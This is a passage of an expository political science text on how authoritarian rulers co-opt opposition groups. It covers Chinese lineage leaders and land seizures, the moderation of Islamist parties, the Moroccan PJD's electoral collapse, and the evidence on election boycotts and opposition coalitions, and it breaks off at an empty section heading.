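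A government can also gain control of an association by giving its leader an official post. Many Chinese villages have lineages, groups of families who share a surname and a known ancestor. Their leaders settle disputes and advise on weddings and funerals. *Elite Capture* (Mattingly 2016) examines what happens when these leaders become village officials and the government wants to take farmland for development.

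Earlier research found that lineages make officials more accountable, because relatives respect an official who repairs the school. Mattingly argues that this incentive restrains officials when small sums are at stake but not when large ones are. In an invented example, a leader's good name is worth 1 a year, and the leader values each year at 90 percent of the one before. A lifetime of respect is then worth 10 (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). The leader would not give it up to steal 2 from the school fund, but would for 15 from a land deal. Villages spend about $15,000 a year on public services, and an acre of seized land can bring local governments roughly ten times as much.

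Mattingly tested whether villagers trust lineage leaders' advice by running a survey experiment in a southern Chinese municipality that planned to seize land and homes. The interviewer read villagers a statement supporting redevelopment and attributed it to an ordinary villager, a lineage leader or a village official. Villagers were 16 percentage points more likely to have confidence in the statement when it was attributed to a lineage leader than to an ordinary villager. The nine-point gap between lineage leaders and officials was not statistically significant. The lineage leaders were hypothetical, so a real one whom villagers knew might have more influence.

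Mattingly then used a 2005 national survey that covered 408 villages. His estimates imply the following rates of land seizure under the current village leadership, before controls:

| Type of village | Villages with a land seizure |
|---|---|
| No active lineage | 15% |
| Active lineage, leader not an official | 6% |
| Active lineage, leader is an official | 22% |

The 16-point gap between the last two rows fell only to 14 points after he controlled for wealth, location and other differences. Villages whose lineage leaders now held office had not been more likely to lose land before those leaders took over, so a lasting feature of these villages is less likely to explain the result. This check can't rule out that leaders might seek office just as local land becomes valuable. Cai, Zhang and Zhao (2022) add some support. In surveys between 2005 and 2016, households received less compensation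 for their land where one clan monopolised village power and officials had close social ties to residents.

Mattingly's later book, *The Art of Political Control in China*, argues more broadly that communities without strong civic groups can resist the state most easily. The land figures don't fit this well, since villages with an independent lineage leader had the fewest seizures. Independence from the state seems to matter more than whether a group exists. Where officials can't rely on lineage leaders, they can use their own informants. *Infiltration* (2019), a chapter of the book, finds that dividing villages into smaller cells, each with someone to watch it, increases compliance with land seizures and birth quotas but takes more resources.

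Villagers often turned against lineage leaders who had helped to take their land. Where land had been seized, residents had joined a collective petition in 38 percent of villages with a lineage leader in office, compared with 7 percent of other villages. The survey did not record what the petitions were about, but Mattingly also found that jobs and incomes did not rise after seizures in villages with a lineage leader in office, as they did after other seizures. The government may therefore be able to use a leader's reputation for only one large deal.

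A leader with an official post may also use it for private gain. In Peng Village, in Guangdong province, the village chief had been the lineage's unofficial leader before taking office. In 2009 the chief and the party secretary won over the heads of the larger families, then those of the smaller ones, and gave about 30 plots of farmland to an entrepreneur. They collected several thousand dollars from nearly every household as down payments on new flats. Nobody built the flats, and both officials fled to the nearby township. The scheme left the state with an angry village, but residents suspected that township officials had shared in the profits, so the chief and the secretary may not have been acting only for themselves.

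## What inclusion does to the included

Many Chinese villagers turned against lineage leaders who took official posts and then helped the state seize land. A party that accepts legal status under an authoritarian ruler can lose its followers in a similar way. But many political scientists expect the party to change first. According to the inclusion–moderation hypothesis, taking part in legal, competitive politics makes radical groups less radical.

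Robert Michels argued early in the twentieth century that Europe's socialist parties built large organisations to win elections and then became too attached to those organisations to risk a revolution. Scholars later made similar arguments about Catholic parties. Recent research is mostly about Islamist parties, which draw their programmes from Islam and are often the strongest opposition in the Middle East.

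### Behaviour and belief

A party moderates its behaviour when it gives up violence, runs candidates and bargains with others, and its beliefs when its members come to accept that rival views may also be valid. In *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, a review of the field, Schwedler (2011) points out that a party can change its behaviour purely for advantage while keeping its old aims. A ruler may not mind, since a party that stays off the streets is little threat whatever its members think. Secular politicians who might one day live under an Islamist government have more reason to care about beliefs.

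Schwedler also warns that scholars often use "moderate" for people who accept limited reforms and don't challenge the elite's power. By that definition, people who demand real democracy may count as radicals.

Inclusion might moderate a party because the party needs votes from outside its core following and has seats and a licence that the government can take away. These pressures can explain why its behaviour changes, but not why its beliefs would follow. Inclusion might also moderate a party because its members get to know rivals by working with them, and because its leaders have to persuade their own followers that taking part is right, which starts an argument about what the party believes.

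The evidence on whether moderation wins votes is mixed. *Bending with the Wind* finds that Islamist parties with more moderate platforms tended to win more support, though this depended on how open the economy was. Kavasoglu and Koehler, in *Social Polarization and Electoral Incentives for Islamist De-Moderation*, show that elections can also push politicians away from moderation. They used a language model to score more than 35,000 speeches that 874 members of Turkey's ruling party, the AKP, gave in parliament between 2002 and 2018. Turkish parties rank their candidates on a list, so the member who took the party's last seat in a district is the most likely to lose it at the next election.

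In districts where voters were sharply split between religious and secular parties, a one-standard-deviation increase in this risk was associated with about 13.5 to 16 percent more intense Islamist rhetoric. Religious politicians there have little chance of winning over secular voters and could lose many loyal ones by trying. In less polarised districts, the risk made no difference, so competition didn't moderate members there either. Only 2.3 percent of the speeches contained any Islamist rhetoric. The AKP also governed throughout the period, and an opposition party that feared a ban might be more careful.

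### Debate in Jordan and Yemen, contact in Egypt

Schwedler compared two parties that both had reasons to moderate in the 1990s. By the middle of the decade, Jordan's Islamic Action Front was routinely cooperating with leftists and liberals. Yemen's Islah party had a strong incentive to find new partners when its alliance with the ruling party began to break down in 1994, but the party as a whole did not change its positions as the Jordanian party had.

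She attributes the difference to internal debate. The Jordanian party argued at length over whether taking part in pluralist politics was justified on Islamic grounds. It then voted, and the losing side accepted the result. Islah was more divided and held no comparable debate. But even in Jordan, Janine Clark found that many Islamists refused to discuss with other parties any question they thought Islamic law had already settled. It may also be that only a party with many moderates can hold such a debate, in which case the debate is more a sign of moderation than a cause of it.

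The political scientist Carrie Rosefsky Wickham puts more weight on contact with rivals. She studied activists who left Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood in 1996 to found the Wasat (Centre) party. They had shunned leftists in the 1970s and 1980s but worked with them for political reform in the 1990s. Wickham argues that they gradually came to believe in positions they had first adopted for tactical reasons. Mona El-Ghobashy describes a related change inside the Brotherhood, where a generation that had entered politics on university campuses gained influence over elders who had been imprisoned. Wickham also found that Islamist leaders were least flexible on issues where their movement already agreed.

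As Schwedler notes, Wickham's most compelling evidence of changed beliefs concerns two individuals, and Wasat's platform did not use the word democracy. The party had no licence in those years, so its founders were only very partially included.

A party can also become more moderate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of its 100 activists are moderates, and 30 radicals leave when the party registers. The share of moderates rises from 40 to 57 percent. This shift is hard to detect from interviews, because foreign researchers mostly meet the more liberal leaders in large cities.

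### Moderation without inclusion

Tunisia's Ennahda became moderate while the state was mostly excluding it. In the 1970s its founders wanted an Islamic state that applied religious law to everyone. Its leaders spent much of the time between then and the 2011 revolution in prison or exile. After the revolution the party won 89 of the 217 seats in the Constituent Assembly, formed a coalition with two centre-left parties and supported a civil state.

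Cavatorta and Merone (2013) argue in *Moderation through exclusion?* that exclusion caused the change, by which they mean rejection by society as well as by the state. In the 1970s the authorities largely tolerated Islamist students, but the left dominated campus politics, and the Islamists found they had almost nothing to say about the economic problems other Tunisians were debating. They had no part in the general strike that the main trade union called in 1978, which was the most important challenge to the regime. They had to choose between changing their ideas and remaining a small circle.

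Ennahda's position on Tunisia's liberal family code suggests that the change was more than a tactic. Ennahda says it accepted the code in the 1980s, when it hoped for legal status. It kept that position after repression resumed, even though it no longer gained anything from doing so.

Prison itself explains less of Ennahda's moderation. Other Tunisian Islamists suffered the same repression and stayed radical, and Ennahda's leader, Rachid Ghannouchi, regarded the repression as an interruption to a change already under way. Tunisia also had brief political openings in the 1980s, and at the end of the decade Ennahda's candidates ran in an election as independents. The hope of inclusion may therefore have contributed. But Ennahda moderated when it had no seats or licence to protect, so inclusion can't be necessary for moderation.

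### Moderation without reward

A party that has moderated still must convince the ruler that it will stay moderate in power. Stathis Kalyvas compared Belgium's Catholic party in the late nineteenth century with Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front in the early 1990s. He argued that the Catholic Church could discipline its radicals and so make a believable promise of moderation, while Algeria's Islamists had no central authority that could do the same.

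Egypt's experience suggests that a believable promise isn't enough to win the opposition a share of power. By the end of the 1990s armed Islamist groups had stopped their attacks, and the Muslim Brotherhood consistently supported elections. The opposition asked for reforms such as presidential term limits and an end to the state of emergency. But the government tried Brotherhood leaders in military courts in 2007. The next year it excluded so many Brotherhood candidates from local elections that the movement withdrew the remaining twenty. President Mubarak's government had Western support and strong security forces, so it had little reason to share power even with an opponent it could trust.

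The Brotherhood won the presidency after Mubarak's fall, but the army overthrew its president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013. The Carnegie Endowment described the repression that followed as the most intense the movement had ever faced. By 2015 young members were pressing for more assertive action, and the movement was struggling over whether to use violence. Exclusion coincided with radicalisation in Egypt but with moderation in Tunisia. One difference is that Ennahda had decades to rethink its ideas, while the Brotherhood had just been removed from elected office.

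Moderation may even make democracy less likely. Tezcür's *Muslim Reformers in Iran and Turkey* studies Iran's Reform Front and Turkey's AKP, which both preferred compromise to confrontation while unelected opponents tried to block their reforms. Tezcür argues that this conciliatory approach held back democratic progress. As Schwedler summarizes his argument, moderation can strengthen an undemocratic state by removing challengers who would otherwise have pushed for deeper change.

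*The Empty Quest for Muslim Democracy* (2026) puts more of the blame on the parties' own beliefs. It argues that Islamist parties without a real commitment to pluralism and civil liberties often use elections to gain power and then slide into authoritarian rule. The Turkish case gives some support to both arguments, since the AKP compromised in its early years and became much more openly Islamist after it defeated the secular establishment.

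### Blame without power

A party that enters government shares responsibility for what the government does, including decisions it did not make. This suits a king who wants to avoid blame. *The King Can Do No Wrong* (2024) reports an experiment with Facebook advertisements in Jordan. The results indicated that the king was more popular than the prime minister and parliament, and suggested that unpopular measures such as large tax rises do less harm to his popularity than to theirs. The king can dismiss ministers when the public is visibly dissatisfied, and the authorities punish people who criticise him openly.

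Williamson (2024) argues in *The Royal Advantage in Power Sharing and Blame Shifting* that ruling monarchs avoid blame in this way more effectively than other autocrats. People expect a president to govern and to answer for the results, but many don't expect this of someone who inherited the throne.

These findings concern cabinets and parliaments in general. A former opposition party may have more to lose than a career minister, because its supporters chose it for its independence. In an invented example, supporters initially see an 80 percent chance that their party still has its principles and a 20 percent chance that it has sold out. The regime then asks the party to sign a series of unpopular measures. A party that has sold out always signs, while a principled one signs half the time to keep its place.

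| Measures the party has signed | Chance, in supporters' eyes, that it is still principled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

A single refusal would completely restore supporters' confidence, since only a principled party refuses. The party could instead argue that it has no choice. If supporters believed that even a principled party would sign 90 percent of the time, they would still be 74 percent confident that the party was principled after three signatures. But they would also have learned that electing it changes little.

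### The fall of Morocco's Justice and Development Party

Morocco's Justice and Development Party (PJD) led the government for a decade under King Mohammed VI, who kept the final say over foreign policy, religion and security. It went into the election of September 2021 with 125 of the 395 seats in parliament and came out with 13. Chatham House's *How Morocco's Islamist party fell from grace* (2021) reports that the prime minister, Saad Eddine Othmani, and all his PJD ministers failed to win seats. (It gives the party's earlier total as 126, but Doha Institute's *How Did the 8 September Election Transform the Political Map in Morocco* gives 125, which also matches the 31.6 percent of seats that other accounts report.)

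The blame explanation starts with the declaration resuming relations with Israel, which Othmani signed in December 2020. The decision came from the palace, and his party, the PJD, had long opposed it. Elcano Royal Institute's *The Moroccan elections of 2021* argues more generally that the PJD was hurt by its subordination to the establishment around the king. Allal (2022), in *Party of Ashes*, also points to the damage inside the party after the king removed its popular prime minister, Abdelilah Benkirane, in 2017.

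The pandemic and economic discontent also hurt the PJD, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But opinion surveys cast doubt on whether the public was angry. The Middle East Institute points out that trust in the government more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and that satisfaction with its performance was fairly high. Moroccans may have credited the king or other parties' ministers with the response to the pandemic. The national figures also don't show what the PJD's former voters thought.

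A new electoral rule made it harder for large parties to win seats. It set the number of votes needed for a full seat by dividing the number of eligible voters, instead of the votes cast, by the number of seats in the district. Suppose a district has four seats and 100,000 eligible voters, half of whom vote, and four parties win 24,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 6,000 votes. A full seat used to require 12,500 votes and now requires 25,000. Under both rules, any remaining seats go to the parties with the most unused votes. The largest party would have won two seats under the old rule and the smallest none, but under the new rule all four parties win one each.

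The PJD would have lost many seats under the rule even if its vote had not fallen. But the rule helps small parties, so it can't explain why the PJD finished eighth. The party must have lost much of its support.

Holding office was not enough to cause that loss, since the PJD had gained seats in 2016 after five years in government. The main changes after 2016 were Benkirane's removal, the Israel agreement and the pandemic, which came too close together for one election result to separate their effects. Turnout rose from 43 to 50 percent, but disillusioned PJD supporters may still have stayed at home, because local elections on the same day may have brought out new voters.

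Karakaya (2019) argues that in a monarchy like Morocco's, a vote for a moderate Islamist party expresses approval of the system. If so, obeying the king should have lost the PJD few votes. The party's collapse suggests that many of its voters wanted something other than to express approval, although some may have moved to other palace-loyal parties, which won the most seats.

ABC News' *Morocco's Authenticity and Modernity Party wins parliamentary election* (2026) reports that the PJD recovered to 54 seats in the September 2026 election after five years in opposition. The National Rally of Independents, which had won the 2021 election with 102 seats, fell to 66. Moroccan voters thus also punish governing parties that never claimed to be independent of the palace, but the National Rally lost about a third of its seats, while the PJD had lost nine-tenths in 2021. The PJD's larger loss is consistent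 with a loss of credibility, though the two elections differed in many other ways.

### Taking part without losing supporters

Some parties avoid the drawbacks of governing by trying not to win. Hamid (2011) argues that Islamist parties often lose elections on purpose. He cites data from 89 parliamentary elections, in which Islamic parties won a median of 15.5 percent of the vote and 15 percent of the seats. These results alone don't prove intent, because some of the parties were unpopular and some faced government restrictions or cheating. The PJD is a clearer case. According to Brookings' *The end of the Moroccan model*, it held back for years to avoid alarming the palace, then won in 2011 when it finally tried to.

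A party outside the cabinet can still bargain for laws its supporters want. Kuwait's Islamists could point to the end of mixed-sex university teaching as a result of working with the government. Bargaining works best for a party whose followers care about particular policies that the ruler can grant without losing much. It is harder for a party that promised democracy, since the ruler cannot deliver that without giving up power.

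A co-opted party's freedom to refuse in public probably matters as much as the size of the concessions. *Shouting in a Cage* (Fenner 2023) disputes the usual view that co-opted parties simply sell out. A party that still opposes the ruler on some visible issue gives its supporters a reason to believe it has not sold out. A prime minister's party is least able to do this, because it has to sign whatever the palace decides or resign. After the 2026 election, the PJD said it would remain in opposition.

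## Boycotting elections or taking part

In 1997 Jordan's Islamic Action Front gave up its 16 seats in the 80-seat parliament by boycotting the election in protest at a voting law that favoured tribal leaders. By 2000 Islamists held only five seats. The party came to regret the boycott, according to *Threaten but Participate* (Frankel 2010). It ran again in 2003, although the government had not changed the law, and won 17 seats.

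A party boycotts an election when it could legally compete but stays out and asks its supporters not to vote. Taking part would give it a platform, perhaps some seats, and a chance to watch the count and collect evidence of fraud, but it would also help the ruler present the election as genuine. Isiksel and Pepinsky, in *Voting in Authoritarian Elections*, call this the democrat's dilemma, because even a vote for the opposition may strengthen the regime the voter wants to remove. *Perversity, futility, complicity* (2026) accepts that the dilemma is real but argues that democrats should usually take part. Autocrats sometimes lose elections, as in Mexico in 2000 and Malaysia in 2018, and a boycott often gives up the best chance of defeating them.

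A boycott can also ruin the party that calls it. Kenneth Matiba won 1.5 million votes in Kenya's 1992 presidential election and boycotted the next one. When he ran again in 2007, he received 8,046.

### How a ruler breaks a boycott

Gandhi (2008), in *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections*, points out that a boycott damages a regime's legitimacy only if most or all opposition parties join it. This creates a coordination problem. In an example with invented numbers, two parties are considering a boycott. If both stay away, there is a 40 percent chance that the ruler will have to concede fair elections, which each party values at 10. If either runs, the boycott fails. Seats are worth 3 to each party if both run, and 3.5 to a party that runs alone and picks up some of the other's voters.

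| A party's choice | Value if the other stays away | Value if the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 4 | 0 |
| Run | 3.5 | 3 |

The two parties do best if they both boycott. But each should boycott only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the other will too, so a rumour of defection may be enough to end the boycott. The ruler can also offer one party campaign money or a licence worth 1. Running alone is then worth 4.5 to that party, and the ruler doesn't have to pay the other. Inclusive Peace (2024) lists the chance to "buy in" loyal opposition parties as one reason rulers hold flawed elections.

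Serbia's opposition agreed to boycott the 1997 parliamentary election, but one of its leaders, Vuk Drašković, changed his mind because he wanted his party to have seats. President Slobodan Milošević and his allies won. Drašković later joined the government as a deputy prime minister, though this doesn't show that anyone had promised him a post in 1997. In Moldova, parliament elected the president and needed a quorum to do so. Opposition parties blocked the vote several times in 2005 by staying away. One of them then agreed to support the ruling Communists' candidate in return for action on several laws.

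The parties' choice also depends on how strong they think the ruler is. If they thought a joint boycott had only a 30 percent chance of success, it would be worth 3, and each would rather run. Buttorff and Dion's formal model in *Participation and boycott in authoritarian elections* (2017) centres on uncertainty about the regime's strength. Buttorff's book *Authoritarian Elections and Opposition Groups in the Arab World* examines how opponents in Jordan and Algeria made this choice. If perceived strength matters this much, the absence of a boycott is poor evidence that opponents consider an election fair.

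### Threatening to boycott

Frankel reviewed 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009. Only about 4 percent, or roughly seven, turned out well for the parties involved. Some of these were quorum boycotts like Moldova's. In the others (Bangladesh in 1996, Peru in 2000 and Thailand in 2006), the opposition had wide public support and combined the boycott with mass protest. A court annulled the Thai election, but the army seized power five months after the vote.

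He recommends threatening a boycott, winning concessions and then taking part. Before South Africa's 1994 election, the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi used such a threat to gain a change to the ballot and more autonomy for his region. In Cambodia in 1998, four parties used one to secure the return of an ousted prince. Both governments badly wanted a fully representative election, and Cambodia's also needed foreign lenders to restore its loans.

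Boycott threats fail when a government doesn't need the opposition to participate. Iraq's Sunni parties demanded changes before the January 2005 election, got none, and carried out their boycott. They won five of the 275 seats, then 55 when they took part that December. Winning a concession can also backfire on the opposition. Iran restored two reformist candidates to the ballot in 2005 after a boycott threat, and the reformist vote then split. Political Violence at a Glance's *Puzzling Patterns in Election Participation* suggests that the threat later worked better, because fear of a mass boycott encouraged insiders to accept Hassan Rouhani's victory.

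Frankel describes the successful threats but doesn't report how often threats succeed overall. His advice also has a limit, since a ruler who knows the opposition will always run has no reason to concede anything. Some parties may have to boycott for other threats to be believable.

The 4 percent figure is hard to interpret too, because it doesn't measure how the boycotting parties would have done if they had run. In Cameroon, three parties that had won 56 percent of the parliamentary vote in 1992 boycotted the 1997 presidential election, and Paul Biya won more than 92 percent of the vote. They might have beaten him, but they believed he had already stolen one election. Caracas Chronicles' *On Boycotts, Futility, and Playing Checkers while G2 Plays Chess* (2018) disputes the claim that research has shown boycotts are futile, and argues that believing it makes Venezuela's opposition easier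 to divide.

### Foreign reactions and later defeats

Frankel's total combines very different events. *Electoral protest and democracy in the developing world* (Beaulieu 2012) separates major boycotts, which most of the opposition joins, from minor ones. Major boycotts are usually protests against unfair rules. Minor ones tend to involve small ethnic, regional or anti-system parties that have little chance of winning seats and want a payment or concession from the government.

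Beaulieu's data cover 765 elections in 118 developing countries between 1975 and 2006. In about 54 of them, or 7 percent, most of the opposition boycotted. Democratic reform of the electoral system was more likely after a boycott with international support. If support was mainly domestic, the government was more likely to make the system less democratic.

In a review of the book, Biggs explains that an "international reaction" could be as little as a comment on the election from a Western government or a body such as the European Union. He also criticises the analysis for treating each election as independent, although both sides remember the last one. Nor did these comments necessarily cause the reforms, since foreign governments may speak up mainly where they expect to have influence.

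Frankel finds that outsiders seldom help boycotting parties, and cites Mali in 1997, where the United States accepted the result despite reported turnout below 10 percent. Beaulieu finds that boycotts can bring reform when outsiders do react, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The hope of foreign attention may encourage parties to boycott. Kelley (2011) asks whether international observers provoke boycotts, which would trouble monitoring organisations, since they generally try to increase participation.

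Smith (2014), in *Election Boycotts and Hybrid Regime Survival*, gives the most favourable evidence for boycotts. He studied 264 governments in 107 countries between 1981 and 2006, all in regimes that were neither full democracies nor closed autocracies. Major boycotts made the ruling side much less likely to lose the boycotted election but more likely to lose a later one. They had no clear effect on coups and other violent removals.

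In *Election Boycotts and Regime Survival*, an earlier version of the paper, Smith (2009) estimated that the risk of electoral defeat is 6.55 times as high for a government that has faced a boycott every year as for one that has faced none. The long-term measure of boycotts behind this estimate is the number of past boycotts divided by the government's age in years. For a government that has faced one boycott in ten years, the estimate implies a risk about 21 percent higher.

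The thesis also separates presidential from parliamentary elections. By the same calculation, one presidential boycott in ten years raises the later risk of defeat by about 42 percent, while one parliamentary boycott lowers it by about a third. Smith suggests that a party gives up little by skipping a presidential race it can't win, whereas parliamentary seats are useful even to the losing side. These estimates are imprecise, however, and their direction matters more than their size.

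Frankel looks at what happened to the party that boycotted, while Smith looks at whether the ruler later lost to anyone. A boycott could destroy that party and still weaken the government enough for another party to win.

The defeats that Smith counts also brought little democracy. Of 209 changes of government, 34 came after at least one major boycott. Politics became markedly less competitive under the new governments in those 34 cases, but only slightly less competitive after changes without a boycott. Hungary was the only country to become fully democratic after a major boycott, and it did so through a transitional government. Smith infers that many boycotting parties want power for themselves more than fair elections. This fits Staffan Lindberg's finding that African countries democratised more when opponents took part, even in unfair elections.

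### Whether weak parties boycott more

Boycotts may look ineffective because weak parties call them. A party that expects to lose badly can boycott and blame the rules, as Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez accused his opponents of doing in 2005. If most boycotters had almost no chance at the polls, a 4 percent success rate would be no worse than they could have expected from running.

Using V-Dem data from around the world, however, Hatungimana and Wuthrich find that major boycotts are unlikely when the regime has more popular support than the opposition, and more likely when the opposition has more. The opposition's weakness therefore probably explains many failed minor boycotts, including some that Frankel discusses, but not the typical major one.

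Their finding also raises a problem for Smith's result. If popular oppositions are more likely to boycott, rulers may lose later elections because their opponents were already popular, rather than because of the boycott. Smith controlled for how competitive the previous election had been, but official results are an unreliable measure of popularity when the government manipulates them or the opposition doesn't take part.

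### Venezuela, Bangladesh and Tanzania

Venezuela's opposition has both boycotted elections and taken part in them. Four leading parties, which held 41 seats, boycotted the 2005 legislative election, and Chávez's side won every seat. Democratic Erosion (2020) quotes the Organization of American States as responding that a democracy needs an opposition committed to elections. Chávez could then pass the laws he wanted, and he later ended presidential term limits.

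In July 2024 Venezuela's opposition took part in a presidential election even though the authorities had barred its most popular politician, María Corina Machado, from running. She backed a retired diplomat, Edmundo González. The electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51 percent of the vote but published no results by polling station. Opposition volunteers had collected the printed tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, and these showed González winning by roughly two to one.

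The opposition could not have produced this evidence if it had boycotted, but the evidence did not bring it to power. The government arrested about 2,000 people, González fled to Spain, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Machado called for a boycott of the legislative and regional elections that May, but other opposition politicians ran, and the ruling party won nearly everything. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Because a foreign military removed him and his party initially stayed in government, his removal is little evidence for or against either electoral strategy.

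In Bangladesh, a 1996 election boycott led by the Awami League resulted in a rule that a neutral caretaker government would run elections. The Awami League abolished the rule in 2011, when it was in power. Its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the 2014 election in response. More than half of the 300 seats had only one candidate, and the government served its full term. The BNP took part in 2018, amid widespread reports of ballot stuffing, and its alliance won only seven seats.

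When the BNP boycotted again in January 2024, the Awami League left 26 seats to a friendly party and encouraged its own members to run as independents, so that voters would seem to have a choice. It won easily. That August, mass protests forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to flee to India. The interim authorities excluded the Awami League from the next election, in February 2026, and the BNP won.

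Hasina fell in 2024 after protests that students began over quotas for government jobs and that grew after the security forces killed demonstrators. That year's election boycott may have helped by leaving people no electoral way to express their anger, but it does not explain her fall, because the 2014 boycott had left them in the same position and the government survived it for ten years.

A ruler can respond to a threatened boycott by barring the party from the election, as happened in Tanzania. The main opposition party, Chadema, demanded changes to the electoral system before the October 2025 election under the slogan "No reforms, no election". In April prosecutors charged its leader, Tundu Lissu, with treason. The election commission then disqualified the party because it had refused to sign a code of conduct. Several small parties still ran, and the commission credited President Samia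 Suluhu Hassan with about 98 percent of the vote.

Frankel's strategy depends on the ruler wanting the opposition on the ballot, but Hassan's government in Tanzania evidently preferred an election without Chadema. Protests broke out on election day, and the UN human rights office cited reports that hundreds of people had been killed. Neither the protests nor criticism from African Union observers stopped Hassan from taking office within days. Tanzania's security forces stayed loyal, unlike the army in Bangladesh, which had stopped defending the prime minister.

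### Repeated elections

How much the opposition loses by boycotting may also depend on how many elections the regime has already survived. *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival* (Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg, 2026) covers 262 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010, of which 98 gave way to democracy and 110 to another autocracy. Closed regimes had a 94 to 96 percent chance of surviving any given year, which compounds to 54 to 66 percent over a decade.

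One classification divides multiparty elections into two types. An election is hegemonic if serious irregularities affected the result or fewer than a quarter of adults could vote. It is competitive if at least a quarter of adults could vote and there is no clear evidence that irregularities decided the outcome.

The first three competitive elections substantially raised the chance that a regime would give way to democracy. That chance then fell, but competitive regimes became about as safe as hegemonic ones only after five or six elections. Repeated hegemonic elections seemed to make a regime steadily safer, though this result disappeared in several alternative versions of the analysis.

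Both types of regime had held about two elections on average, so the estimates for long sequences depend on a few survivors, such as Botswana and Singapore, which may have been unusually secure from the start. Bernhard and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by using how well organised a country's parties were to predict how many competitive elections it held. This works only if party organisation has no direct effect on a regime's survival, which is doubtful because Kavasoglu found that rulers were less likely to co-opt well-organised opposition parties.

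If the pattern is causal, an opposition loses most by boycotting one of the first few competitive elections and much less by boycotting a hegemonic one. But the opposition may not know in advance which type of election it faces, because the ruler can decide to falsify the result after people have voted.

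## Opposition coalitions and how often they win

Opposition parties that don't boycott an election must decide whether to run against one another. In a pre-election coalition, they agree to back one candidate, divide the districts among themselves or govern together if they win. Coalitions win more votes than parties that run alone, but researchers disagree about how much uniting helps the opposition win. A coalition that narrowly loses can leave its members worse off than before.

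The simplest advantage of a coalition is that it combines votes that would otherwise be split. Suppose a ruling party has 45 percent of the vote in a district, and two opposition parties have 30 and 25 percent. The ruling party wins if they run separately, but loses by 10 points if they agree on one candidate and keep all their voters. If one in five of the smaller party's voters switches to the ruling party instead of supporting the joint candidate, the result is a tie.

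PoliSciData's *Conditional Democrats* reports a survey experiment in Malaysia in which support for opposition candidates was strong at first, but voters shifted when they considered a victory that would bring an outcome they did not want. This suggests that coalitions risk losing such voters.

A coalition can also help after the polls close. If the ruler falsifies the count, supporters of several parties share a reason to protest. A strong joint result may also persuade judges, officials and police commanders that the ruler is about to fall. Pop-Eleches and Robertson give two examples of such defections in *Information, Elections, and Political Change*. In Serbia in 2000, important members of the elite began to desert the regime only after the opposition published its own count and exposed the fraud. In Ukraine in 2004, the government won the official count, but the courts and security services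 abandoned it during mass protests.

A ruler who learns that the opposition is stronger than expected may tighten control, and security forces impressed by the ruler's resolve may decide to help. Pop-Eleches and Robertson studied political change between 1992 and 2008 and concluded that similar electoral conditions can lead to either more or less freedom.

### What the partners must agree on

Coalition partners have to choose one leader, decide which party runs in which district, and divide the ministries they hope to win. Only one politician can become president, so the others mostly receive promises that the winner may not keep.

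Opposition parties can also benefit from running alone. Wahman (2012), in *Uniting Against Autocrats*, explains that an ethnic party in Kenya could win local seats among its own group and confirm its leader as the group's main representative, even with no hope of winning the presidency. It could also wait for the ruler to offer it a cabinet post, and the prospect of such offers helps keep oppositions divided.

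In this example with invented numbers, running alone is worth 2 to a smaller party. Joining a coalition is worth 8 if the coalition wins and its leader gives the party the promised share in government.

| Chance that the coalition wins | Chance that the leader keeps the promise | Payment before the election | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 100% | 0 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 1.6 |
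| 40% | 50% | 1 | 2.6 |

The party joins only in the second and fourth cases. It needs a reasonable chance of victory, and it must either trust the leader or receive something in advance.

Opposition coalitions are uncommon. The opposition coordinated in about 20 percent of the 111 elections Wahman examined, compared with roughly half of elections in a study of Western Europe that used somewhat different definitions. Coalitions were more likely when conditions favoured an opposition victory and when the opposition's policies clearly differed from the government's. Both factors mattered more than the electoral rules.

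A party's policy promises limit whom it can work with. A party that promised workers more protection would disappoint them by joining a government that opposed that protection. A party that mainly promises its supporters jobs and contracts can deliver them under almost any president, so it has less reason to commit to a coalition before the election. It may also prefer a small coalition to a broad one, because fewer people then share the same number of jobs.

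### Whether uniting causes victory

*Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Howard and Roessler, 2006) makes the most influential case for coalitions. Competitive authoritarian regimes are electoral autocracies in which the opposition can mount a serious challenge. Howard and Roessler examined why a few elections in these regimes produce a "liberalizing electoral outcome", which often brings in a government considerably less authoritarian than the last. Using a statistical comparison of countries and a case study of Kenya, they concluded that the opposition's decision to form a coalition was especially important.

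One objection is that coalitions may form because the ruler is already weak. If an economic crisis empties the treasury and ministers start to desert, opposition parties have more reason to unite, but the ruler might then lose even to a divided opposition. *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (Wahman 2012) found signs of this in 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. Coalitions were more likely when the opposition had a realistic chance of winning.

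Wahman found that united oppositions won more often, and argues that parties unite partly because pooling resources helps them. Opposition unity was also followed by gains in democracy, but these were short-lived and came mainly from elections the opposition won. Some of the gains may also reflect how democracy is measured, since ratings tend to rise when power changes hands, regardless of what the new government does.

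Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way give even less weight to the opposition's choices. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), they argue that regimes with dense economic, social and political ties to the West usually democratised after the Cold War, because abuses quickly hurt politicians at home. Where those ties were weaker, the outcome depended more on the strength of the ruling party and the state. Rulers with a disciplined party and loyal security forces could withstand a united opposition, while those without them might fall to a fairly weak one.

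The ruling party's strength helps explain why similar coalitions have different results, but it is hard to judge before a crisis. A party may look disciplined mainly because its members have not yet had a good reason to leave. A coalition could give them that reason, and so help cause the weakness that appears to explain its victory.

Opposition parties don't always need to unite to win. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 even though the main parties of the left and right ran separate candidates.

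### How often oppositions win

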